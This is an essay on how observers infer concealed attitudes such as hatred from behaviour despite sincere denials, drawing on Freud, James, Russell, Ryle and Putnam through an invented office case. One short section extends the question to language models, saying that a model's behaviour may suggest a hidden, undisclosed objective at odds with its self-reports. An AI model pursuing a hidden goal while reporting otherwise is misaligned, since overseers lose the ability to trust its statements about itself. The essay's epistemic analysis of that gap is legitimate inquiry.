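# Inferring Hidden Attitudes from Behaviour

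## What is being inferred when someone is said to hate a person they claim to like?

People regularly attribute attitudes to others who deny having them. A wife decides that her husband is angry although he says he is not. Employees decide that their manager despises someone he praises in public. They usually base the judgement on conduct. The person behaves as an angry or contemptuous person would, and nobody can think of a better explanation. Doctors infer diseases from symptoms in much the same way. This reasoning is often sound, but here its conclusion contradicts what the person says about his own attitude.

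In an invented case, Martin says he is fond of his colleague Ruth. Yet for a year he has left her off invitations, told others about her mistakes but not her successes, and arrived late only to her talks. A coworker who has noticed this asks him whether he hates Ruth. Martin says of course not, he likes her, but the coworker concludes that he hates her.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the observer's reasoning looks like this:

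1. Martin's behaviour towards Ruth forms a pattern and is not a run of accidents.
2. Hatred of Ruth would explain the pattern.
3. No rival explanation explains it as well.
4. So Martin probably hates Ruth.
5. So his denial is false.

A rival explanation accounts for the same behaviour without the concealed attitude, in this case hatred. Perhaps Ruth always speaks on the mornings when Martin takes his children to school, and perhaps his job is to report anyone's errors.

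Each step can fail on its own. Step 1 fails if the observer has noticed the slights and forgotten the favours, so it depends on how well people read the behaviour of others. Step 2 depends on what hatred is, and on whether acting as though you hate someone amounts to hating them. Step 3 matters most, because the strength of the inference depends on how much more likely a year of such behaviour is if Martin hates Ruth than if he does not. Any doubt about step 3 carries over to step 4. Step 5 raises the questions of how well people know their own attitudes, why behaviour should ever outweigh a sincere denial, and whether a denial can count as evidence for what it denies.

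Steps 2 to 4 are an inference to the best explanation, also called abduction, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example close to Martin's case. You know that Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, and someone tells you that she has just seen them jogging together. You conclude that they have made up because that would best explain the sighting, although the two facts do not guarantee it and you have no statistics about former friends who jog together. Then you learn that Tim and Harry are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss. You are as sure of the row and the jog as before, but they may no longer support your conclusion.

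New information could weaken the conclusion about Martin just as easily. If Ruth told him last winter that she wanted to keep her evenings free, the missing invitations are only weak evidence for that conclusion, even though the observer was right about what happened.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman named this kind of reasoning "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. The definition reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* requires the observer to be able to reject all the alternative hypotheses before drawing the conclusion. Harman (1973), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, gives explaining someone's behaviour by his mental states as one example. He also holds that a person who cannot rule out the competing possibilities does not know her conclusion, even if it happens to be true, and by that standard many confident judgements about colleagues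 are not knowledge.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out a further gap. People can compare only the explanations that have occurred to them, and the winner may be "the best of a bad lot", which is why step 4 includes the word "probably". Some defenders of the inference similarly say it supports only the conclusion that the best explanation is probably true, or approximately true. Approximate truth seems to me the more useful idea for office life, because an observer may have detected real hostility in Martin but given it too strong a name.

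### What hatred would have to be

An attitude is a lasting state directed at something, such as hating a person, wanting an outcome or believing a claim. A disposition is a tendency to act, think or feel in certain ways in certain circumstances, such as Martin's tendency to leave Ruth's name off a list. Philosophers disagree about whether an attitude is anything more than a set of dispositions. Either way, an attitude need not be a sentence in the mind. Harman discusses the belief that 104 + 3 = 107, which most people hold only implicitly, and argues that someone can believe, desire or fear something without explicitly representing it in the mind. If hatred works the same way, Martin could hate Ruth without ever having thought the words "I hate Ruth".

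Attitudes also differ from episodes of feeling. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a woman named Alea fears dogs even when she isn't feeling afraid, because she is disposed to feel fear when a dog is nearby. Hatred seems to come in both forms. *Why We Hate* (Fischer, Halperin and colleagues, 2018), a review of the psychology of hate, describes an urgent, short-lived hatred that follows a dramatic event and a chronic hatred that can last for years after it. The two forms reinforce each other. When Eran Halperin interviewed people about their experiences of hatred, more than half described something ongoing, and the rest described a more acute event.

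This difference affects how we should interpret Martin's denial. Step 4 is about a standing attitude, since nobody supposes that Martin has been seething continuously for twelve months. But when the observer asks him, Martin may check what he is feeling, find nothing that resembles hatred, and say so. His answer can accurately describe how he feels at that moment while giving us little evidence about his attitude over the year.

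Fischer and colleagues distinguish the standing attitude of hatred from anger, contempt and revenge by what the person who feels it wants. An angry person wants to change the other person, a contemptuous person wants to exclude them, and a vengeful person wants to even out the suffering. Someone who hates wants to eliminate or destroy the target, whether physically, socially or by humiliation. They also believe the target is bad by nature, so better behaviour that would soothe an angry person may not soothe them. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the evidence for this account is preliminary.

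If Fischer and colleagues are even roughly right, the observer has a problem at steps 2 and 3, because they also say that these emotions can produce similar actions. Contempt would also lead Martin to leave Ruth off invitations, and passing on her mistakes could be revenge for some old injury. To infer hatred from three habits, the observer has to work out what Martin is trying to bring about, and the habits do not show this very clearly. Knowing their history would help. In the studies Fischer and colleagues review, hatred at work goes with experiences of humiliating treatment, especially from people with more power. If Ruth had once been Martin's boss and had mocked him in meetings, hatred would be a much less surprising hypothesis. Without such a history, "he is hostile to her" is easier to defend than "he hates her", and people who say the second often mean only the first.

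Step 5 needs separate care because Martin has said both that he does not hate Ruth and that he likes her. If he hates her, the first statement is false, but the second might still be true. The philosophical article *Hating the one you love* (2008) defends the view that loving and hating the same person can be a consistent experience, though it raises difficulties about how the two fit together psychologically. The people we hate are often people we are close to. So the observer may be right that Martin hates Ruth but wrong to dismiss his fondness as a pretence.

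### Four ways to conceal an attitude

A concealed attitude is one that a person denies or does not mention, whether or not they are aware of it. This definition is deliberately broad and covers at least four situations.

Martin may know that he hates Ruth and lie about it, because hatred is an ugly thing to admit and he has to keep working with her.

Martin may hate her without knowing it. This kind of concealed attitude is called unconscious, and his denial of it is sincere. Self-deception is one way this can happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) minimally defines a self-deceived person as someone who holds on to a false belief against the evidence because of some motive or emotion, and who may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Martin, for example, might change the subject whenever anyone mentions the guest list. Philosophers disagree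 about whether such a person also believes the truth at some level, so the distinction between lying and not knowing is less sharp than it seems.

A man who is said to hate Ruth, but claims to like her, may have the feeling without ever having named it. Something tightens in him when she begins to speak, and he puts it down to a dull subject or a long morning. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2007) describes a similar case in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*. His wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for the anger and doesn't find it. He still thinks he is wrong, as he usually is in such cases, because his wife reads his face better than he reads his own experience. He then asks what kind of mistake this is. The anger might be nonconscious, or a mere disposition, or he might feel it and give it the wrong label, or he might simply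 misjudge what he is feeling. Most people will recognise the story, but it includes no independent check on whether his wife was right, so it works better as an illustration than as proof.

Finally, Martin may be unable to report his attitudes at all. Infants and animals ordinarily can't, yet observers still explain what they do by what they want or fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* notes that some philosophers count it an advantage of inference to the best explanation that it can support belief in the minds of other species whose behaviour is unlike ours. This inability is stranger to imagine in an adult who talks, but suppose Martin says "I'm fond of her" about every colleague out of good manners, and his feelings have no influence on the words. Then he is neither lying nor honestly mistaken about his feelings, because he has not examined them.

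Ruth could miss an invitation under any of the four accounts of Martin. If he is lying, he crosses her name out on purpose. If he does not know that he hates her, he forgets to add it. If he has never named his feeling, he thinks about inviting her, finds the idea tiring and puts it off. If he cannot report on himself, he leaves her out and says something pleasant about her afterwards. The late arrivals and the selective reports also fit all four accounts, so we could establish from this behaviour that Martin hates Ruth and still not know which account is true.

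Small slights, each with a ready excuse, are also what a fairly careful liar would produce, though perhaps a liar would take more care to hide the pattern. To choose between the four explanations, the observer needs other kinds of evidence. A message in which Martin complains to a friend about having to be nice to Ruth would point to lying. Real shock at seeing a year's guest lists together would point away from it. Even a confession would need some interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that few people would say you had introspected if you discovered your anger by seeing your own face in a mirror. If Martin studies the guest lists and says "I suppose I must hate her", he may only be drawing the same inference as the observer, from the same evidence.

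Halperin asked 40 Israelis to think of an event in which they had felt hatred. According to Fischer and colleagues, all 40 immediately said that they had never felt it, though they knew others who had. Some of them then described moments in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict when they had wanted to bomb a large Palestinian city, or to do everything they could to destroy the Palestinians. Fischer and colleagues take this to show how unwilling people are to acknowledge hatred. Their reading is natural, but people might give the same answers if they were hiding their hatred from the interviewer, had hidden it from themselves, or kept the word for something worse than what they had felt.

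Harman's account of testimony helps to sort these possibilities. In a passage that opens the chapter on testimony in *Inferring and Explaining*, he divides trust in a witness into two inferences. The hearer infers that the witness says something because he believes it, and then that he believes it because he saw it happen. Applied to Martin, the first inference is that he denies hating Ruth because he believes he does not hate her, and the second is that he believes this because it is true. The first inference is wrong if Martin is lying, and the second is wrong if he is honestly mistaken. If he cannot report on himself at all, his words never express a belief about his feelings, so there is no belief for the first inference to identify. Anyone who rejects his denial must therefore explain both where it went wrong and the invitations.

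### The same question about a language model

A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, and often train further to act as an assistant or agent. Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside the system so that its output scores better on a measure the developers have chosen. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer or act, which researchers call a chain of thought. So a model, like Martin, leaves a record of behaviour and a record of statements about itself, and the two can disagree. The behaviour may suggest a hidden objective, which is an undisclosed goal that shapes what the system does. Behaviour could also contradict a harmless statement, such as the language model Grok's insistence, on Schwitzgebel's blog, that it would name the crow as its favourite animal 100 percent of the time. Asking the question afresh many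 times would test this. If "octopus" came up, the statement would be false, but it would still be unclear whether the model had lied, had misjudged itself or had no means of reporting its own tendencies.

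## Why might behaviour outweigh a sincere denial?

Suppose Martin has asked himself whether he hates Ruth, found no hatred, and sincerely said so. The coworker, who has only watched him, still thinks he hates her. Most people would give Martin's word extra weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a person usually knows his own thoughts and feelings directly, while others have to infer them from evidence. The entry allows for exceptions, since people sometimes learn about their own states of mind from others.

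According to Philosophy Talk's *The Puzzle of the Unconscious*, most contemporaries of Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, believed that the mind is automatically aware of its own contents. If they were right, Martin's sincere denial would be conclusive, and the coworker would have to find another explanation for the missing invitations.

Freud, the psychologist William James and the philosopher Bertrand Russell all thought that a man in Martin's position could be wrong about his own attitude, but they disagreed about what his mistake would be. For Freud, hostile thoughts about Ruth could affect what Martin does without his ever being conscious of them. For James, Martin would have felt the hostility all along but never called it hatred. For Russell, a wish to harm Ruth would be a regularity in Martin's behaviour that he had failed to notice.

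### Freud on acts we cannot account for

Freud argued that some mental acts are unconscious in his 1915 essay "The Unconscious", which *Das Unbewusste* (2016) reprints in the original German. He starts with the gaps in what we are aware of. An idea comes into your head and you don't know where it came from, you reach a conclusion without having noticed yourself reasoning, or you call someone by the wrong name. These events have no connection with the rest of your mind if every mental act has to be conscious, but they make sense if you assume some unconscious acts in between. Freud thinks that making sense of them justifies going beyond what we directly experience.

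Freud then argues that the assumption requires no new kind of reasoning. You are conscious only of your own mental states, and you infer by analogy that other people are conscious too, because this makes sense of what they say and do. Freud admits that hardly anyone goes through these steps, and that we just assume others resemble us. In psychoanalysis, you apply the same inference to yourself. If you cannot connect some of your acts with the rest of your mental life, you judge them "as if they belonged to someone else", in the translation quoted in LacanOnline's *Reading 'The Unconscious'* (2010). Freud adds that people often understand perfectly well in others the kind of act that they refuse to recognise in themselves.

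Suppose someone shows Martin a year of guest lists with the names changed and asks what the host thinks of the woman who never appears on them. He would probably say that the host dislikes her. If he then learns that he is the host, he needs a reason to change his answer, because the lists are the same as before. He may remember something that isn't in the lists, such as Ruth telling him that she wanted her evenings free. But he can't rely on "I would know if I disliked her", because he and the coworker disagree about whether he would know.

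We explain other people's behaviour by crediting them with conscious minds. Freud sees that if I read my own acts as another person's, I ought to conclude that there is a second consciousness in me. He objects that a consciousness whose owner knows nothing about it lacks the most important feature of consciousness. The hidden processes also seem to be independent of one another, so there might have to be a third consciousness, a fourth, and so on. His strongest objection is that some of these processes, as he finds them in analysis, work quite unlike conscious thought. He therefore concludes instead that some mental acts lack consciousness. Freud (1912), in *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis*, had already discussed the rival idea that consciousness can split, so that one part loses touch with the rest.

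The change undermines Freud's claim that we would not be departing from our ordinary way of thinking about people, because we do not ordinarily think that they have mental acts which nobody is aware of and which work unlike any we know. His comparison gives Martin a good reason to look at his own conduct as a stranger would, but much less reason to expect the explanation to be unconscious.

Freud relied partly on hypnosis for that. LacanOnline reproduces his account of a demonstration like those he had watched the French neurologist Hippolyte Bernheim perform. A doctor hypnotises a patient on a hospital ward and tells him to meet him with the doctor's umbrella when he comes back, and to hold it open over the doctor's head. The doctor goes out and returns, and the patient, no longer under hypnosis, does exactly as instructed. When the doctor asks him what he is doing, the patient is embarrassed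 and says something about the rain, and supposing that the doctor would want to open his umbrella indoors before going out.

The patient seems to offer this explanation in good faith, but the onlookers know it is wrong because they heard the instruction. The coworker has to infer Martin's motive from his behaviour, since nobody was present when he came to hate Ruth, if he ever did. The demonstration is good evidence that people can be sincerely mistaken about why they act, but we cannot learn from it how often this happens outside hypnosis.

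Hatred poses a further difficulty because, according to Freud, a feeling is by nature something we feel and are therefore conscious of. Michael (2020), in *Unconscious Emotion and Free-Energy*, says this intuition is why unconscious emotion seems paradoxical. Freud defends analysts' habit of speaking of unconscious love, hate and rage, but says that strictly speaking there are no unconscious feelings in the sense in which there are unconscious ideas. Sometimes a person feels the emotion but connects it with the wrong thing, because repression (the process that keeps an idea out of consciousness) has cut it off from the idea it belonged to. In other cases, repression stops the emotion from developing, leaving only the beginning of one in the unconscious.

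If Martin tenses up whenever Ruth speaks and blames the dull subject, he fits Freud's description of a misdirected feeling. He is conscious of the tension but not of its connection with Ruth. If he feels nothing at all, Freud can still say that a hostile idea about her is affecting him, but this claims less than "Martin hates Ruth" normally suggests. That gap matters less if hatred is a standing attitude rather than a feeling.

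### The stone in the road

Freud's best-known inference of this kind comes from his 1909 case history of Ernst Lanzer, known as the Rat Man after one of his obsessions. On the day the woman he loved was due to leave the place where they were both staying, Lanzer knocked his foot against a stone in the road. He felt obliged to move it aside, because her carriage would come that way in a few hours and might have an accident. A few minutes later he decided this was absurd, and felt obliged to go back and put the stone in the middle of the road again.

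Lanzer's explanation was that he had done something silly and corrected it, but Freud held that putting the stone back was as much a part of the compulsion as moving it. He thought Lanzer moved the stone out of love for the woman and put it back out of a hatred for her that he was unaware of. In Freud's view, when the second half of a compulsive act cancels the first, love and hate of about equal strength are often in conflict.

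Freud was right that Lanzer's explanation is incomplete. It gives a reason for regretting that he moved the stone, but not for putting it back. If you decide that you have been overanxious about a stone, you can stop worrying and walk on. You don't need to restore the danger, and doing so takes some trouble.

Hatred would explain why Lanzer put the stone back, but so would a general compulsion to undo whatever he had just done. A man with that compulsion might also re-close a gate or turn a book face down again, with nobody's safety at stake. The encyclopedia entry *'Notes Upon a Case of Obsessional Neurosis' (Rat Man)* mentions that Lanzer also imposed prohibitions on himself about trivial matters, which suggests that not all of his compulsions were about people he might secretly hate. But it also reports that his obsessive thoughts involved fatal injuries to his girlfriend and even to his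 father, who was already dead, so Freud had more evidence than the stone. Still, a man may be tormented by the thought of an accident because he wishes for it or because he dreads it, and the thoughts alone do not show which.

Freud had another kind of evidence in mind as well. In the 1915 essay he says that if we can influence conscious life successfully by acting on the assumption of an unconscious, this success proves that the unconscious exists. Lanzer's case gives limited support to that. According to the entry, the analysis "allegedly" lasted a little more than eleven months and ended in a complete cure. Even a real cure might have come from months of attention by a sympathetic doctor, or from the passage of time. (Freud was also willing on occasion to count a patient's denial in favour of his interpretation, which raises problems of its own.)

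Martin might add Ruth to an office guest list, decide that he was fussing too much about her feelings, and delete her name. Thinking that he was fussing would explain why he stopped worrying, but not why he took her off the list. Deleting her name would be better evidence of hostility than never adding it, because forgetfulness couldn't explain the deletion. A coworker who suspects hostility would still have to find out whether Martin does the same with other people's names.

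### James on feelings without names

William James answered many of Freud's arguments a quarter of a century before Freud published them. In a chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James went through ten supposed proofs that unconscious mental states exist and replied to each. He criticised the idea as "the sovereign means for believing what one likes in psychology".

James answers nine of the ten in much the same way. They include cases in which people wake up at an hour they fixed the night before, wake with the solution to a problem, or carry out a practised routine while thinking about something else. He usually replies that they may have had conscious thoughts which they forgot at once, or that the brain may have done the work without producing any thoughts. He explains the complicated things people do in a trance, and know nothing about afterwards, as conscious acts they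 have forgotten. As evidence, he points out that a hypnotised person may remember everything if the hypnotist says during the trance that they will.

Both replies apply to Martin. Perhaps he felt some conscious hostility, thinking "not her" for half a second while writing the list, and had forgotten it by lunchtime. Or perhaps he copied last month's list, as he always does, without thinking of Ruth, in which case there may have been no hostility.

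James thought the tenth proof was harder to answer. We sometimes discover that we were wrong about our own state of mind. We realise that we are bored by something we thought we were enjoying, or in love with someone we thought we merely liked, or we find jealousy in our motives that we had not suspected. Defenders of the unconscious conclude that the boredom, love or jealousy must have existed unconsciously before we noticed it, and that the same state has now become conscious.

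James replies that this confuses two different states of mind. A man who decides that he has been in love for weeks without knowing it is confusing having a feeling with knowing all about it. His earlier feeling was fully conscious, but he had not named it. It was directed at the same woman, developed into what he feels now, and was similar enough to deserve the same name. But the stronger feeling he has today did not exist weeks ago in an unconscious form.

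He makes the same point with the consonants B and P. The voice sounds in B but not in P, and most people hear the difference without being able to say what it is. Someone who learns to pick out the voice has a new experience, rather than uncovering one that was hidden inside the old one.

On this account, Martin might look back over the year and say, "I suppose I've hated her since last spring." He would be naming a year of small, conscious reactions, such as the sinking feeling when her name came up on his phone. His earlier denial was sincere because he had felt these reactions without calling them hatred. James also gives the coworker a better question than "Do you hate her?", which requires Martin to classify himself in an unflattering way. If the coworker asks "What is it like when she starts talking?", Martin only has to describe the feeling.

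If Martin answers that it isn't like anything, James's view helps the coworker less. James insists that a feeling exists only as we feel it, so he could not say that Martin was full of hatred he didn't feel, only that Martin's brain has acquired a tendency to leave Ruth out.

James's account has a weakness too, because it relies on memory. He says the earlier feeling was conscious, but the man in love judges this afterwards, when, as James himself says, he has a much more inflamed feeling for the same person. If Martin convinces himself in June that he hates Ruth, he may remember an ordinary dull meeting in March as a painful one. A diary he kept in March would be better evidence of how he felt then than his memory.

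Scholars disagree about how much James rejected. The philosopher Eric Thomas Weber argues that James refuted each of the ten justifications, that Freud later repeated many of the same arguments without mentioning the refutations, and that readers should resist the more recent claim that James supported a Freudian unconscious. But in the chapter itself, James seems to me to allow that a person may be unaware of much that guides his behaviour, though he refuses to call any of it an unconscious idea. He accepts that brain processes with no thought attached can produce the same results as reasoning. He also accepts that parts of consciousness can split off from the rest, and promises numerous proofs of this in a later chapter.

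This makes his dispute with Freud look partly verbal, and Freud half concedes this. In the 1915 essay, Freud says that arguing over whether latent states are mental or physical risks becoming a quarrel about words. He prefers to call them mental because we know nothing about their physical nature but can describe them quite well as ideas, aims and decisions. Both men could agree that something in Martin, of which he is unaware, leads him to leave Ruth out, but they would disagree about whether it is a thought about Ruth.

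### Russell on wanting without knowing

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell held that we discover our own motives the same way we discover other people's, by observing what we do and inferring the desire that would lead to it. On this view, a person has no special access to his own desires, so his sincere denial doesn't settle what he wants. An outsider may even judge better, because he has less reason to prefer a flattering answer.

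Russell begins with animals. A hungry animal is restless until it finds food, and then it settles down. It desires whatever ends the restlessness. People are restless in the same way, but they also have theories about what would satisfy them. Russell calls a desire conscious when the person's theory is right, and unconscious when the person does not know what would satisfy them. He describes an unconscious desire as merely a causal law of our behaviour, and compares it to a force in mechanics, which is a convenient way of describing how things move. On this view, Martin has no concealed object inside him for an analyst to find.

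Punishment is one of Russell's examples. Someone who punishes may believe that he wants to improve the offender, even though his actions tend mainly to make the offender suffer. On Russell's theory, we could tell which he wants by seeing what would satisfy him. If the offender reforms without having suffered and the punisher is still discontented, he probably wanted the suffering.

Russell thinks that all wishes start out unconscious and that we learn about them only if we take the trouble to notice. Most of us are too lazy, and credit ourselves with whatever wishes the current theory of human nature leads us to expect. A man who punishes because he wants to cause pain has heard that decent people punish in order to reform, so he supposes that he does too, without ever having known what he really wanted. Russell accepts that people do repress wishes, but he doesn't think this is the usual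 reason they are unaware of them. He thinks that self-deception, in the sense of knowing about a wish and then hiding it from oneself, is often a myth.

Russell also imagines a man whose lover has jilted him. The man wants revenge but is too proud and civilised to admit it to himself, and his restlessness turns into a desire to travel. He finds the East disappointing until he hears that his former lover has also been jilted. He believes he sympathises with her, but he suddenly enjoys the scenery much more.

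Fischer and colleagues distinguish hatred from contempt and anger by what the person wants. Martin's three habits did not show what he wants, but his reactions to events might. Suppose Ruth moves to another department, so he no longer has to see her. If he only wanted to avoid her, he should lose interest. If he keeps asking about her and is cheerful for a day when her new project fails, he wanted more than to avoid her.

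The test can mislead, though. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if someone wants an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite, Russell's theory implies that he wanted the punch. Similarly, a promotion might put Martin in such a good mood that he stops slighting Ruth, but it would be odd to conclude that he had slighted her because he wanted a promotion. So the coworker also has to ask whether the slights stopped because Martin got what he wanted. That is a question about his mind, which Russell had hoped to replace with one about his behaviour.

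### How far the comparison with other minds goes

Freud compared discovering our own hidden motives to discovering that other people have minds. Two main kinds of inference can support the belief in other minds, and one helps the coworker more than the other.

The traditional defence of inferring mental states from behaviour is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a burn. When I burn myself, it hurts, and I cry out and wince. Other people are made of the same stuff and do the same when they are burned, so I can infer that they are in pain too. Critics object that this generalises from a single case, my own, and that I can never check the result by feeling someone else's pain.

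The argument is even weaker for an attitude that its owner does not notice. A coworker who reasons, "When I leave people off lists, it's because I can't stand them," knows this because their own dislike was conscious, but they have to infer a dislike that Martin cannot find when he looks. At best, the coworker can recall once discovering a dislike of their own after the event, and James would say that they had merely named a feeling they already had. The coworker may also be someone who never forgets a name, in which case their omissions are a poor guide to those of a colleague who forgets everything.

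The other defence is inference to the best explanation. Philosophy Talk compares it with looking under the bonnet of a car. Finding a box of tissues in my car gives me little reason to expect one in yours, because the tissues don't explain anything about how the car behaves. Finding an engine gives me good reason to think your car has one too, because the engine explains why my car moves. Similarly, my mind explains much of what I do, so minds very likely explain what other people do.

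This suits the coworker better, since an explanation does not have to resemble anything they have felt. But it also shows why someone can be certain that Martin has a mind and still have little idea whether he hates Ruth. The existence of other minds is a very good explanation of human behaviour partly because it has hardly any serious competitors, whereas Martin's behaviour has many possible explanations besides hatred, including the school run, bad memory, contempt and a habit of copying last month's list.

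The best explanation also has to cover Martin's denial, since that is behaviour too. If he likes Ruth, the denial is easy to explain, because people who like their colleagues generally say so when asked. If he hates her, the coworker must also assume a reason why he would sincerely deny it. Freud, James and Russell each offer one, but it may not be true of Martin.

A complete explanation accounts for both what a person does and what he says. In the umbrella case, the instruction explains why the patient opened the umbrella, and his ignorance of the instruction explains why he talked about the rain. Likewise, an explanation that accounts for both Martin's invitations and his words is better than one that leaves his words unexplained, even if the latter fits the invitations slightly better.

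Martin also knows things that the coworker does not. He may have recommended Ruth for a post last year and told nobody. Even if Russell is right that Martin has no special access to his own desires, Martin has seen far more of his own behaviour than anyone else. So it is worth asking him why he thinks he likes Ruth before setting his answer aside.

The coworker would benefit most from evidence, separate from the slights, of how Martin talks when he dislikes someone. If he used to insist he was fond of an old boss, then admitted years later that he had loathed the man from the first week, his sincere word about Ruth would count for less. But if his friends say he has always noticed his own dislikes before anyone else did, the coworker should probably go back and ask about the school run.

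## Is acting as though you hate someone the same as hating them?

Suppose the coworker asks about the school run and learns that Martin's children are grown up, and the other innocent explanations fail too. The coworker now has a year of behaviour that looks exactly like hatred, along with Martin's sincere word that he likes Ruth. Whether anything is left to find out depends on what hatred is.

If a man gets up at noon every day, he is a late riser by definition, and there is nothing more to infer. If he is pale and tired every day and you conclude that he is anaemic, you are inferring a hidden cause, and a blood test could prove you wrong. "Martin hates Ruth" just redescribes what the coworker has seen if hatred is like late rising, but if it is like anaemia, the coworker is making an inference that could be mistaken however well the behaviour fits.

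### Hatred as a pattern

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle defended something close to the first answer in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He pointed out that you can explain why a glass broke by saying that a stone hit it, or by saying that it was brittle. The stone's impact caused the breakage. Calling the glass brittle means that it would break if something hit it, not that a second event happened inside it. Ryle thought that "he boasted from vanity" explains a boast in the same way, as one of the many things the man does to win admiration. On this view, a coworker who says that Martin left Ruth out because he hates her is describing the omission as part of a pattern in his behaviour, not claiming to have found a hidden cause.

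Even so, the coworker has to infer Martin's general tendency from a year of his behaviour, and that sample may be misleading. Calling something brittle is partly a claim about what would happen if it were struck, and saying that Martin hates Ruth is partly a claim about what he would do if, for example, she applied for a job he was filling.

Ryle could also explain a sincere denial. He thought that a vain man never feels vain. The man feels resentful when people ignore him and buoyant when they don't, but he feels no special pang of vanity. If he did, he would be the first to know how vain he was, instead of the last. Similarly, Martin may feel irritation, boredom and occasional satisfaction, but no distinct pang of hatred. He could then sincerely deny hating Ruth because he wrongly assumes that hating her would involve such a pang.

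Schwitzgebel holds a more recent version of this view, called dispositionalism. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, quote his definition: to believe something is to match, to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects, the "dispositional stereotype" for believing it. The stereotype is the set of tendencies we expect in someone with that belief, including tendencies to think and feel certain things as well as to act in certain ways. Those tendencies also depend on the person's other attitudes. Crane and Farkas cite the Victorian philosopher Alexander Bain's example of a man who is convinced that giving up stimulants would make him healthier and happier, but still goes on taking them. Similarly, Martin could hate Ruth but invite her to everything because their manager reads the guest lists.

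Schwitzgebel's best-known case is Juliet, an invented white professor who sincerely says that people of all races are equally intelligent, but often behaves as if she thought otherwise. Some philosophers say she judges the races to be equal without really believing it. Others say she switches between two contrary beliefs, or holds both at once. Schwitzgebel thinks she may be somewhere between believing it and not believing it, because "believes" is a vague word, like "bald", and once you have described all her dispositions there is no further fact about what she believes.

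If we extend this to hatred, Martin matches the stereotype in his guest lists, his gossip and his lateness. He departs from it in what he says and perhaps in what he feels, for example if he is pleased to find himself sitting next to Ruth at lunch. So there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether he hates her.

Dispositionalism also treats Martin's denial differently. If hatred is a hidden cause, a sincere denial is only evidence about whether the cause is there. For a dispositionalist, Martin's readiness to say that he likes Ruth, and the friendly thoughts that go with it, are a small part of liking her. The coworker therefore can't dismiss them as unreliable, though Martin's many other tendencies may outweigh them.

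### Hatred as the best reading of a person

According to interpretationism, to have an attitude is to be best understood and predicted as having it. Its best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Dennett points out that you can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its program. He thinks that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires. Davidson argues that someone trying to understand a stranger's words and actions together has to assume that the stranger is fairly consistent and right about most things, because otherwise she cannot work out what any of his words mean.

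An interpretationist would tell the coworker to look for the attitude that makes the most sense of everything Martin says and does, rather than check him against a stereotype. Suppose Martin recommended Ruth for a promotion. People don't typically recommend those they hate, so this seems to count against hatred. But if the new job is in another city, the recommendation makes good sense as a way of getting rid of her.

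Interpretationism implies that Martin hates Ruth if and only if that interpretation makes the best sense of his behaviour. This includes all of his behaviour, even what he would do in situations that haven't arisen. The coworker has seen only part of it, and may not have thought of the best interpretation. Two interpretations could also work equally well. For example, Martin might hate Ruth and have good manners, or he might like her and be jealous of her reputation. Dennett accepts that in such a case there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation is correct.

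When Martin sincerely denies hating Ruth, he is interpreting his own attitudes. Davidson thought that interpreters must presume that speakers generally know what they think, so we should initially favour Martin's interpretation, though we can still reject it for a better one.

### Hatred as an inner cause

Representationalism is the view that to have an attitude is to have an inner state with the right content and causal role. Crane and Farkas describe the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, in which a belief is something like a sentence in an inner language, and its role in the mind makes it a belief rather than a desire. Representationalists agree that attitudes come with dispositions, but they also care about the mechanism that produces those dispositions.

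For a representationalist, then, Martin hates Ruth only if a suitable inner state, directed at her, causes the slights. He might instead forget her name because he met her late in life, repeat her mistakes because they make funny stories, and arrive late to her talks because he dislikes the room she always books. In that case he would not hate her, even though the coworker would have seen exactly the same behaviour over the year.

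Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, supports this way of thinking with the history of polio. Doctors first identified the disease by its symptoms. After the discovery of the virus, they said that some patients with every symptom but no virus had never had polio. Putnam argues that the doctors had not changed the meaning of the word, because they had always meant the disease normally responsible for those symptoms. He thinks we use "pain" similarly, for the usual cause of wincing and crying out, and that a cause is not made up of its effects. If "hatred" works like this too, Martin could behave in every way as though he hated someone without hating them.

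The comparison is limited because nobody has found a state that underlies hatred the way a virus underlies a disease. Nobody knows which state to look for inside Martin, or whether everyone who hates has the same one. A representationalist can explain clearly what would make the coworker wrong, but can't yet test for it.

Representationalists can easily explain how someone could sincerely deny an attitude that their behaviour suggests. Some appeal to fragmentation, the idea that the mind keeps some of its stored information apart from the rest. Martin might draw on a friendly assessment of Ruth when someone asks him about her, and on a hostile one when he writes a guest list. If he denied hating her, he would be accurately reporting the friendly assessment but leaving out the hostile one.

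### People who never wince, and a machine that looks up its answers

Putnam argues against logical behaviourism, the theory that all talk about minds is talk about actual and possible behaviour. He asks us to imagine a community of "super-spartans", who have trained themselves for years to suppress every sign of pain. They don't wince, scream, sweat or clench their fists. They may admit they are in agony, but in a pleasant, even voice. They dislike pain as much as we do, but they think it important not to show it.

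A behaviourist might point out that their children would still cry. So Putnam supposes that after millions of years their children are born already sharing the adults' beliefs, and nobody in the community ever shows pain. Then one adult gives up the code, starts to wince and groan, and reports that his pains are no worse than before. A behaviourist could now accept that the whole community feels pain, because one member has displayed it. But this implies that if that man had never lived, it would have been improper to say any of them felt pain, which Putnam finds absurd.

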